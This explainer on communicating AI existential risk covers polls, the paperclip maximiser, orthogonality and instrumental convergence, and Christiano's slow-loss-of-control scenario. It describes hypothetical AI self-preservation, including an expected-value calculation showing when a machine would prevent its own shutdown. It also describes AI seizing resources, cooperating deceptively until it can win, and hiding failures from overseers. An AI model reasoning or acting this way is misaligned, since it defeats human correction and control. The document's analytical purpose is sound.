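# Explaining existential risk from AI to non-specialists with illustrative scenarios

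## What has to be explained, and to whom

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The argument for taking this risk seriously is abstract, so people who explain it to non-specialists usually tell a story about how a disaster might unfold. In the best-known story, a machine destroys humanity as a side effect of making paperclips. Such stories can help listeners follow the argument, but listeners may also mistake the example for a prediction.

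The difficulty of finding a good story to explain AI risk came to public notice in September 2026. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic after three years of research there and at its competitor OpenAI. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", which Landymore (2026) quoted the following week in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The same month, Coxon admitted to needing practice at explaining how the catastrophe would come about. He wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as Associated Press reporters quoted in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

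Coxon expected systems that could soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Such systems might take control from humans in many ways, and nobody can say which. This is part of what makes the risk hard to explain. The warning sounds empty without a specific scenario, but a scenario describes only one possibility, and listeners may find that particular sequence of events unlikely.

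### The argument in plain words

Coxon's warning concerned superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual worry about such a system is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. For example, a company wants its customers to get help but trains its customer service system to close as many complaints as possible, and the system learns to close complaints without solving them. Nobody intended this, and the system has no hostility towards the customers. ABC News describes misalignment as AI models acting without authorisation, coordinating with one another or evading oversight. These behaviours are possible results of the mismatch, which may exist for a long time before anyone sees a symptom.

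The argument that this ordinary engineering problem could lead to extinction relies on two further claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that capable agents with very different goals have the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

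The argument is that developers may build a superintelligence and fail to make it pursue what they want. If the orthogonality thesis is right, its intelligence will not correct the failure. If instrumental convergence is right, the system will have reason to stop people from switching it off and to take resources they need, whatever its final goal. Since it is far more capable than people, it may succeed.

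People dispute every step of the argument. A critic can deny that anyone will build a superintelligence soon, expect ordinary training to produce good enough goals, doubt that real AI systems pursue goals so single-mindedly, or expect people to notice the problem and intervene in time. Storytellers add details such as paperclips, an engineered virus or a date, which are not part of the argument itself.

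### Four things that audiences confuse

A thought experiment is an imagined case that isolates a principle, and it can be as unrealistic as the principle requires. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, is a thought experiment, so the fact that nobody would ever build one is not an objection to it.

An illustrative scenario is a case described to make an argument clear, not to predict events. It has to be more realistic than a thought experiment, because a step that could not happen would not illustrate the argument. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, outlined a scenario in which, according to ABC News's summary, attackers create new pathogens in a laboratory, deliver them to several target locations and infect large populations. The outline shows what such an attack would require without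 committing RAND to the view that anyone will attempt it.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability and usually a date. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Tom's Hardware reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A forecast doesn't have to describe how the event would happen, so a person can accept or reject Hubinger's number without picturing a particular way for humanity to die.

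Fiction exists to entertain or move its audience, and authors pick events for their dramatic effect. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. A film may contain a sound argument, but viewers cannot fault the director if it does not.

People mix up fiction, illustrative scenarios and risk assessments because the same events can appear in all of them. A nuclear war set off by a machine is the premise of *The Terminator*, one of the scenarios that ABC News lists, and a risk that RAND's researchers tried to assess soberly. They concluded that "at present" AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if militaries build AI models into the chain of decision or if models gain unauthorised access. The film and the assessment differ in what the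 author claims about the events, and a listener who hears only the events cannot tell what that claim is. News coverage often gives little help. The opening sentence of the ABC News story lists an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and a planet of paperclip factories as ways AI could wipe out humanity, and only the phrase "as one thought experiment goes" marks the last as a different kind of scenario.

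Sceptics sometimes dismiss the whole collection with a single label. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, told the same reporters that the arguments for AI doom "don't really hold water" and called them "sci-fi". That may be fair to many of the stories, but a sceptic who wants to rebut the argument also has to identify which step fails.

### What non-specialists believed in late 2026

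Few Americans now come to the subject without an opinion. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That seems right, but someone who puts the chance at only one in a thousand can believe this too, and can honestly be very concerned about something that "could potentially" happen.

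Fewer people agree when the question is more demanding. A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month, which Landymore reports, asked how large the chance was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June that asked whether extinction from AI was likely. The polling company YouGov had earlier asked 20,810 adults about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", and in a separate survey asked about "a technology" doing so.

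| Poll | View that respondents expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about two thirds |
| YouGov, earlier poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
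| YouGov, separate survey | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will cause it | 41% |
| Jain, May to June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | "Almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity | 17% |

These polls differ in date, sample and method, so the table doesn't show how opinion changed. It does show that "most Americans fear extinction from AI" and "about a quarter of American voters expect it" can both be accurate reports. YouGov found slightly less concern that "a technology" would end the human race than that AI would, which is odd because AI is a technology. The surveys took place at different times, which may explain the gap. Naming AI may also bring a picture to mind when "a technology" does not.

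The public often has a different danger in mind from the one in the argument above. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. This answer doesn't show ignorance, since many AI researchers also see the greater danger in people using AI against their enemies, according to ABC News. But a speaker explaining misalignment should expect about half the audience to be thinking about terrorists and hostile governments.

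General unease about AI is also weak evidence of concern about extinction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast" in the United States and 8% said "too slow", while 27% said "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. That is the closest any of these polls comes to covering the other half of existential risk, the permanent loss of power without extinction. But people have many reasons to want AI to slow down. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main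 concern was job losses, including his own.

Roser's comparison covers five surveys of general attitudes, all with randomly recruited samples, and in each one more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The wording affected the size of the gap, because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. In Pew's surveys, the "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since. Pew's latest interviews date from June 2026, so Americans were uneasy about AI well before Coxon resigned.

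People can also worry about extinction without treating AI as a priority. In the survey that Jain presents, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that what people think about a subject, how they feel about it and how they act on it are separate things. A poll answer may reflect a real expectation or a passing feeling prompted by the question.

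Audiences also differ. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61% among American liberals and 44% among conservatives, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to be more fearful about the future, and Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain. Who is speaking also matters. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Politico poll, 26% thought those leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt.

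None of these questions tests whether people know the argument, and pollsters have good reason not to try. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that surveys of the general public ask about high-level attitudes and avoid technical terms, and that around a fifth of people still answer "not sure" to some questions. So there is plenty of evidence that Americans are worried about AI, but very little about whether they could explain why a superintelligence might be dangerous.

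### What counts as success

A scenario succeeds if the listener can restate the argument, knows which parts of the story were illustration, and has a view of how likely the risk is that does not depend on how vivid the story was.

Suppose a speaker describes an AI system that releases a virus to stop its operators from shutting it down. A listener who remembers only that AI might make a virus has missed the argument, which is that a system with goals different from ours might prevent us from correcting it. The listener should also understand that the virus is just one example, so better protection against viruses would block this story without removing the system's reason to resist shutdown. If a duller version of the same argument would have left the listener with a much lower estimate of the likelihood, then the storytelling raised the estimate, rather than the reasons.

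A sceptic who puts the risk near zero fully meets this standard if they can restate the argument accurately and name the step they reject. Being frightened by the scenario is not enough to meet it.

A rise in concern is easier to measure than understanding, since experiments on AI risk messages can detect it with a question or two, but it is a poor substitute. A false or confused story can frighten people as much as an accurate one. People may also become concerned about the wrong thing, such as hostile governments when the subject was misalignment. And a good explanation ought to make some listeners less concerned. The 17% who told Politico's pollsters that they were "almost certain" hold a much stronger view than Hubinger, who gave a figure of "more than 10%", and they might reasonably become less sure once they see how many disputed steps the argument contains.

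Experts disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is, so a communicator can't measure progress by whether listeners move towards an agreed figure. Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than one in ten within a decade. Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, finds the arguments childish. Both know the technology well, and a listener who understands the argument could side with either of them.

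## What the paperclip maximiser shows, and how it is misread

The paperclip maximiser appeared in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University. Bostrom first used the example to show that an AI need not have human motives. A superintelligence might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, he wrote, or its sole goal might be something "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he suggested that it might have such a goal because well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The machine then turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The story has no characters or date, and Bostrom did not describe how the machine overcomes anyone.

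Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the reasoning behind the story in the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. Paperclips were one of several examples, along with counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered what would happen if the programmers set a limit of a million paperclips. In Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview about the book, he gave a short version in which the machine might eliminate humans so that nobody could switch it off, and might use the atoms in their bodies to make more paperclips.

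### Who thought of it, and what it was about

*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) credits Bostrom with creating the thought experiment, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, believes he had the idea first. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, about a hostile AI "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July. Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known public mention, but it doesn't settle who had the idea first, because academics usually write conference papers months before they present them. The two men also knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his, and none has come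 to light.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also differ over what the story was about. In 2018 Yudkowsky said he had meant a complete failure to control what a superintelligence pursues. The system ends up with a goal that nobody chose and that looks random to us, and the most efficient way to satisfy it happens to be a tiny molecular structure shaped like a paperclip. Nobody in this version asks for paperclips, whereas Bostrom's programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, which sounds more like specifying the wrong goal. Researchers now call a badly specified goal "outer misalignment", and use "inner misalignment" for cases where the makers specify one goal and training accidentally produces another.

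Editors of an online reference work on AI alignment later adopted Yudkowsky's account and renamed its entry "squiggle maximizer", because many readers thought the story was about an AI that someone had told to make paperclips. Critics of the change replied that these are separate ideas and that each deserves its own name. The surviving documents partly support the critics. Yudkowsky did not explain where the AI's goal came from in his message of March 2003, so the claim that he meant an accidental goal rests on his later recollection, whereas Bostrom explicitly mentions the programmers' mistake in his paper. But the argument works with either cause, since it begins with a machine that already has the goal.

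### The argument in steps

1. A superintelligence could have making paperclips as its only final goal, meaning the only thing it pursues for its own sake. This is the orthogonality thesis, applied to one goal.
2. Such a machine will usually make more paperclips if it stays switched on, keeps its goal and gains resources, so it has reason to do all three. This is instrumental convergence.
3. People might switch the machine off or change its goal, and their bodies and surroundings contain useful matter. The machine therefore has reason to remove them, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. This applies instrumental convergence to human beings.
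4. The machine is powerful enough to overcome human resistance. This is an added premise about power, and neither thesis supports it.
5. So if anyone builds such a machine, it will destroy humanity as a side effect of making paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis is named after orthogonal lines, which meet at right angles like the axes of a graph. If one axis represents intelligence and the other final goals, the thesis is that nearly every point on the graph corresponds to a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, not wisdom about which ends are worth pursuing.

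Bostrom's wording allows for exceptions, since he writes "more or less any" both of the levels of intelligence and of the goals that could go with them. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, says the thesis is false if taken literally. His paper *General Purpose Intelligence* excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. It then defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

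The orthogonality thesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, at least one possible mind is an agent that pursues paperclips. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also defends the strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted or defective in any way. He asks readers to imagine aliens who pay people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make more paperclips, and they would still remember to eat and plan ahead. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid could reason in the same way.

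Instrumental convergence concerns what is useful to an agent, so it does not depend on the agent having instincts. Bostrom discusses five aims that many intelligent agents are likely to share because they would help in a wide range of situations: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that places no value on its own life can have reason to survive if it has a goal it could still advance later.

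An agent has reason to protect its goals from change because it judges any change by the goals it has now. If an agent wants X, and turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, it has reason to refuse. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom applied this to a friendly machine, which would have reason to stay friendly. Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee that he would then commit murder. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

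Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that the goal would last once there were many machines. If the machines copy themselves and no central authority enforces the goal, those that put slightly more effort into copying and slightly less into paperclips will eventually outnumber the rest. This is a good objection to the image of a universe full of paperclips, but it is less reassuring about humanity, which might be extinct before the machines lost the goal.

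The premise about power needs its own defence. In 2003 Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful and "quite possibly" unrivalled. In his 2012 paper, he adds that an agent competing with others of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile, and he concedes that the possibility of rivals complicates the agent's reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. A listener can therefore accept both theses and still reject the conclusion, for example because they expect many AI systems to restrain one another.

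### Clips and stamps

A small calculation shows why a machine might have reason to prevent a shutdown even if it has no fear of death. Suppose that it makes 1 million paperclips a year and could run for ten years, but that there is a 50% chance its operators will switch it off after the first year. If the machine allows this, it has an even chance of making 1 million clips or 10 million, so its expected output is:

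0.5 × 1 million + 0.5 × 10 million = 5.5 million clips

If the machine can prevent the shutdown with certainty and without losing any production, it makes 10 million paperclips. A machine that chooses the plan with the higher expected output will prevent the shutdown.

The machine would rank its options the same way if it made stamps or vaccine doses instead of paperclips. Its expected output would still be 5.5 million if it allowed the shutdown and 10 million if it prevented it. The result depends on three features: the machine's only goal is output, it could go on producing for years, and a shutdown would stop it.

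Changing those features can change the result. If the goal covered only the first year's production, the machine would make 1 million clips either way and would have no reason to resist. If the original goal also included a penalty of more than 4.5 million clips for resisting, the machine would do better to allow the shutdown.

Resistance might also fail. Suppose the machine has to act at the start, and if it fails, the operators switch it off before it has made any clips. If the chance of success is *p*, resisting yields an expected 10*p* million clips, which is more than the 5.5 million from cooperating only when *p* is above 0.55. A machine with a 30% chance of success would expect 3 million clips from resisting, so it would do better to cooperate. Whether the machine resists therefore depends on how powerful it is. Bostrom similarly warns that a machine that behaves well only because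 doing so serves its goals would stop as soon as it expected to gain more by destroying humanity.

### What the story does not show

The story illustrates a logical possibility and does not show that anyone will build such a machine. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom explains that the orthogonality thesis makes nearly every combination of goal and intelligence logically possible, but does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Yudkowsky likewise treats the thesis as a claim about possible designs, which leaves open whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip-making AI or a nice one.

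The story gives no date for the arrival of superintelligence. When Oxford University Press asked when a machine would become superintelligent, Bostrom answered "Nobody knows" and recommended spreading expectations over a wide range of dates.

The story also doesn't indicate how likely a disaster is. It assumes the steps that critics dispute in order to show what would follow from them.

Bostrom leaves even the machine's methods open. He thinks we can predict the convergent aims a superintelligence would pursue, but "not the specific actions" it would take to achieve them.

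### Why paperclips

A trivial goal helps listeners concentrate on the reasoning. If the imagined machine were trying to win a war, they might blame whoever gave it that goal, and if it were trying to cure cancer, they might argue about how much a cure is worth. Paperclips are harmless and dull, so listeners have to look at what the machine does to get them to see why the story ends in disaster. Paperclips also clearly illustrate how far an AI's goals could be from ours, because few people would expect an intelligent being to care about them above everything else.

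But the choice also makes the story easy to dismiss. In a comment below the Oxford University Press interview, a reader, Martin Tornberg, called the example "nonsensical", arguing that no superhuman intelligence would have such a goal. Other people ask why anyone would program a machine to do this.

The paperclip example also makes failure seem obvious, because anyone could see that a planet of paperclip factories was a bad outcome. In 2003 Bostrom went on to describe a subtler danger, a "false utopia" that we might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Listeners who know only the paperclip example may not think of this possibility.

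Finally, the story is dated. Bostrom imagined programmers designing a goal system, but developers now train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing and then on feedback about their answers, without specifying a final goal. A listener who knows this may reasonably ask what the paperclips correspond to in a real system, and the story does not help answer that.

### Common misreadings

The machine in the paperclip argument understands people well enough to outwit them, and it may know that they would object to what it is doing. Some people instead picture a stupid machine. Chen's article describes the danger as an agent that "lacks common sense", which suggests a machine too dim to notice that nobody wants so many paperclips. People could probably stop a machine like that. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to part of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that pursues its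 goal of making people smile by manipulating their facial muscles. The AI knows that its makers meant something else, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant.

Others misread the story as one about malice. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that most of the dangerous goals are not evil in themselves and that the trouble comes from "sub-goals that are incompatible with human survival". The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, objects to AI dystopias because he sees no reason for intelligent robots to want to depose their masters. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom could agree with it. But Pinker's objection overlooks instrumental convergence, which gives the clip-making machine a reason to take control of its own off switch even though it has no desire for power.

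Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, explains that the phrase can stand for any goal that is not very close to what humans want, including goals that people would find hard to understand. People who take the paperclips literally may be wrongly reassured because nobody plans to build such a machine. Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, quotes Bostrom's remark that the analogy "extends to any AI". This is too strong, since a machine whose goal covers a single year may have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, more carefully write "almost any final goal". In their example, a machine trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics, would have reason to take resources that people depend on.

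The misreading closest to the truth is that the whole problem is a careless instruction. The Register (2015) explained that we tell the machine to manufacture paperclips when we really want a few factories and a more efficient way to make money. But a clearer instruction can still fail. Miles suggested to Bostrom a limit of 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that the machine would then try to maximise the probability of having made exactly the right number. People could still interfere by switching it off, and once it had made all 1,000 clips it could keep counting them, perhaps with equipment the size of a planet.

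Bostrom gives the same answer in *Superintelligence*. A reasonable AI would never be completely certain that it had made its million paperclips, so counting them again would always have a slightly higher expected value than stopping.

This answer depends on conditions that are easy to forget. In a footnote about a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, Bostrom says that it could go on acquiring resources if doing so had no relevant downside for it. *Superintelligence* makes an exception for an AI whose motivation is "of a special kind" or whose goal penalises very wide effects on the world. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should also give an AI less reason to start vast building projects. One participant in its online discussion argued that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals rather than one overriding objective,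 and would settle for a good enough result on each, as people do.

Another reason clearer instructions may not be enough is that training could give a system a goal its makers never specified. The system may then pursue that goal even if they word their requests perfectly. Yudkowsky has said that this was his original point, and listeners will miss it if a speaker describes the paperclips as the result of a badly phrased order.

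### "Anything that clever would see the goal is pointless"

Tornberg objects that a mind far better than ours at nearly everything should be able to see that paperclips are not worth destroying a planet for, so one might expect it to stop. This is the best objection that newcomers raise.

Bostrom replies that a mind can be extremely intelligent, in his sense, without being reasonable about its goals. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

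Bostrom extends the reply to morality. Suppose there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understood them would feel moved to act on them. Even then, a machine might be unable to understand them fully and still be powerful enough to reshape the world.

Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must believe that a human society with vast resources and a million years to work on the problem could not design a highly intelligent agent that pursues paperclips. They must also believe that nobody could build an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If an oracle existed, someone could connect it to an ordinary human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. The AI would ask the oracle which action would produce the most paperclips and then carry it out, so the two together would amount to a superintelligent paperclip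 maximiser.

Armstrong also thinks the wording gives the objection much of its appeal. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would arrive at the same morality, but ridiculous that all highly efficient algorithms would end up doing the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reply that a chess computer has the wrong kind of intelligence. They accept that a superintelligence could escape human control and that intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis), but they argue that both claims are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis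 is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They conclude that an argument combining the two claims is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

Müller and Cannon then test the argument using one meaning of "intelligence" at a time. If the machine has general intelligence, it should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how it becomes a threat. A chess program can beat any human player, but it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider facts outside the game, such as its need for electricity and its opponents' weaknesses. They argue that a system able to consider such facts should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

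Müller and Cannon imagine a successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The argument for existential risk requires this system to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find no good reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that the line is unnecessary, because the system might have both thoughts and act only on the first. A paperclip maximiser could predict exactly what a moral philosopher would say about its goal without the prediction affecting what it does. In Yudkowsky's account, the machine judges every action, including rewriting its own goal, by how many paperclips it would produce, and never evaluates whether the goal is justified.

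Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of reply and regard it as a large extra assumption. Kant held that greater rationality brings both a better understanding of what is right and a stronger motive to do it. Hume denied this. The dispute over paperclips therefore depends partly on an old disagreement about whether someone can fully understand that a goal is worthless and still have no motive to give it up. A speaker who tells listeners their objection is simply a mistake is claiming to have settled that disagreement.

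Müller and Cannon are cautious about their conclusion. They accept that AI with great instrumental ability could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they "could well be wrong somewhere" about the main argument.

Other critics accept the orthogonality thesis but think that people draw too much from it. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and implies very little about which minds training is likely to produce. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and conclude that an intelligent machine's goals are effectively random. Since most possible goals leave no room for human beings, they infer that disaster is almost certain. But developers do not pick goals at random. Nearly all of them want systems that people can live with, and they train for that. The orthogonality thesis does not settle whether giving an AI goals compatible with ours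 would be about as easy as giving it any other goals, or extremely hard.

Some of Bostrom's own statements encourage the confusion. He told Oxford University Press that most final goals would lead a sufficiently capable agent to destroy humanity. This is a claim about the range of possible goals, but a listener could easily take it to mean that most superintelligent machines would be deadly. In 2012 he wrote that it was "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cared only about the decimals of pi than one that valued human welfare. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support this engineering claim, which he made before developers began to train AI systems on much of the internet.

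Armstrong is more careful on this point. He expects particular teams to build the first advanced AIs, using particular methods and with particular goals in mind. For these teams, he writes, the thesis is mainly a warning that they cannot rely on intelligence alone to give a system good goals. We cannot use thought experiments to determine how often training will fail to give real systems good goals.

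## Choosing a scenario that fits the claim

A speaker who finds the paperclip maximiser too strange or dated can tell another story, but it will usually illustrate a different claim. The tale of King Midas, for example, is about a badly chosen wish and does not help a listener see why a machine might stop people from switching it off. The speaker therefore has to decide which part of the argument the audience needs to understand, and then look for a story that explains it.

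| Kind of scenario | Claim it can illustrate | What it leaves out | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tales of wishes and magic servants | Getting exactly what you asked for can be a disaster | A machine that understands its makers and resists them | Careful wording would solve the problem |
| The gorilla problem | A species can lose control of its future to a more capable one | Where the more capable side's goals come from | Intelligence brings a desire to dominate |
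| Slow loss of control | Humanity could lose power without a sudden attack | In some versions, any misaligned AI system | Nobody gets hurt, and there will be plenty of time to act |
| Behaviour of real systems | AI systems sometimes do what their instructions forbid | Superintelligence, and most of the steps to catastrophe | The takeover has begun, or this is only a bug |
| Films and novels | People could lose a conflict with machines | Why the machines would act as they do | Robots will come to hate us |

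### Strange cases and familiar ones

A strange scenario like the paperclip maximizer isolates the logic, but it can seem irrelevant to the AI systems that listeners use. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* makes this point about the classic arguments, since the most advanced systems now "seem much more human" than the people who devised those arguments expected.

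A familiar case helps listeners see at once why the risk matters, but they also bring what they already know about that case. If a speaker compares an AI system to a ruthless company, listeners may assume that the AI is greedy or that a court could fine it. The argument depends on neither assumption, and the second makes the problem look easier than it may be. Speakers can reduce these misunderstandings by saying where the comparison fails.

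It is hard to explain an unfamiliar technology without comparing it to something, and even people who call AI a "tool" are using a metaphor. Some critics still doubt that any comparison is safe. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the terms people use for computer systems "actively distort our cognitive understanding" and misdirect public concern, and that utopian hype and fears of rogue machine minds both rest on broken metaphors.

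### Old tales and analogies

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, then finds he cannot eat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the name "King Midas problem" for giving a machine an objective that omits something people care about. The tale is short, most adults know it, and it shows that a wish can be fulfilled exactly and still ruin the person who made it.

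Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), which many people know from the Disney film *Fantasia*, adds a problem of control. An apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and forgets the spell that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves keep fetching water and the house floods. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used this story to warn about machines that act too fast for people to intervene.

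The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" keeps going because it is mindless, and it does nothing to avoid the axe. A superintelligence would foresee the axe and might hide it. Both tales also end reassuringly, because a god lets Midas wash his gift away in a river and the sorcerer comes home in time to stop the flood. A speaker who uses either tale should ask the audience what would happen if nobody could undo the magic.

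Russell's gorilla problem supports the premise that a more capable agent can overcome a less capable one, which the paperclip story relies on without supporting. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans decide. People clear gorillas' forests because they want the land, though few wish gorillas any harm.

The gorilla analogy is weaker on goals. Natural selection gave humans their appetites for food, territory and status, whereas developers build and test AI systems and can decide not to release them, an opportunity gorillas never had with humans. Listeners may also conclude that intelligence itself produces a wish to rule, an idea Steven Pinker rightly rejects.

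Historical cases can make a pattern of failure seem less exotic. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects examples from many fields in which a similar pattern "has already caused serious harm", to show that worries about superintelligence involve recurring kinds of failure. Such a catalogue can show that a kind of failure is possible, but it leaves out cases where the same pattern did no harm, so readers can't use it to estimate how often to expect disaster.

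### Slow loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an AI catastrophe in two parts. He thought it would probably differ from the one many people imagine, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

In the first part, AI systems become extremely good at achieving whatever people can measure. Reported crimes, for example, are much easier to count than actual crimes. Automated law enforcement therefore reduces complaints and makes citizens feel safer, but eventually it does so by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Companies and legislatures go wrong in similar ways. People get richer for a while, but they gradually lose the ability to steer their society, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

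The second part is about what training might produce. Developers search through a huge number of possible behaviors for a system and keep those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own ends would also score well, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would be helpful until a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. They would then have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. The paperclip machine that cooperates until it is likely to win reasons the same way, but Christiano also explains how ordinary training could produce a machine with such a goal.

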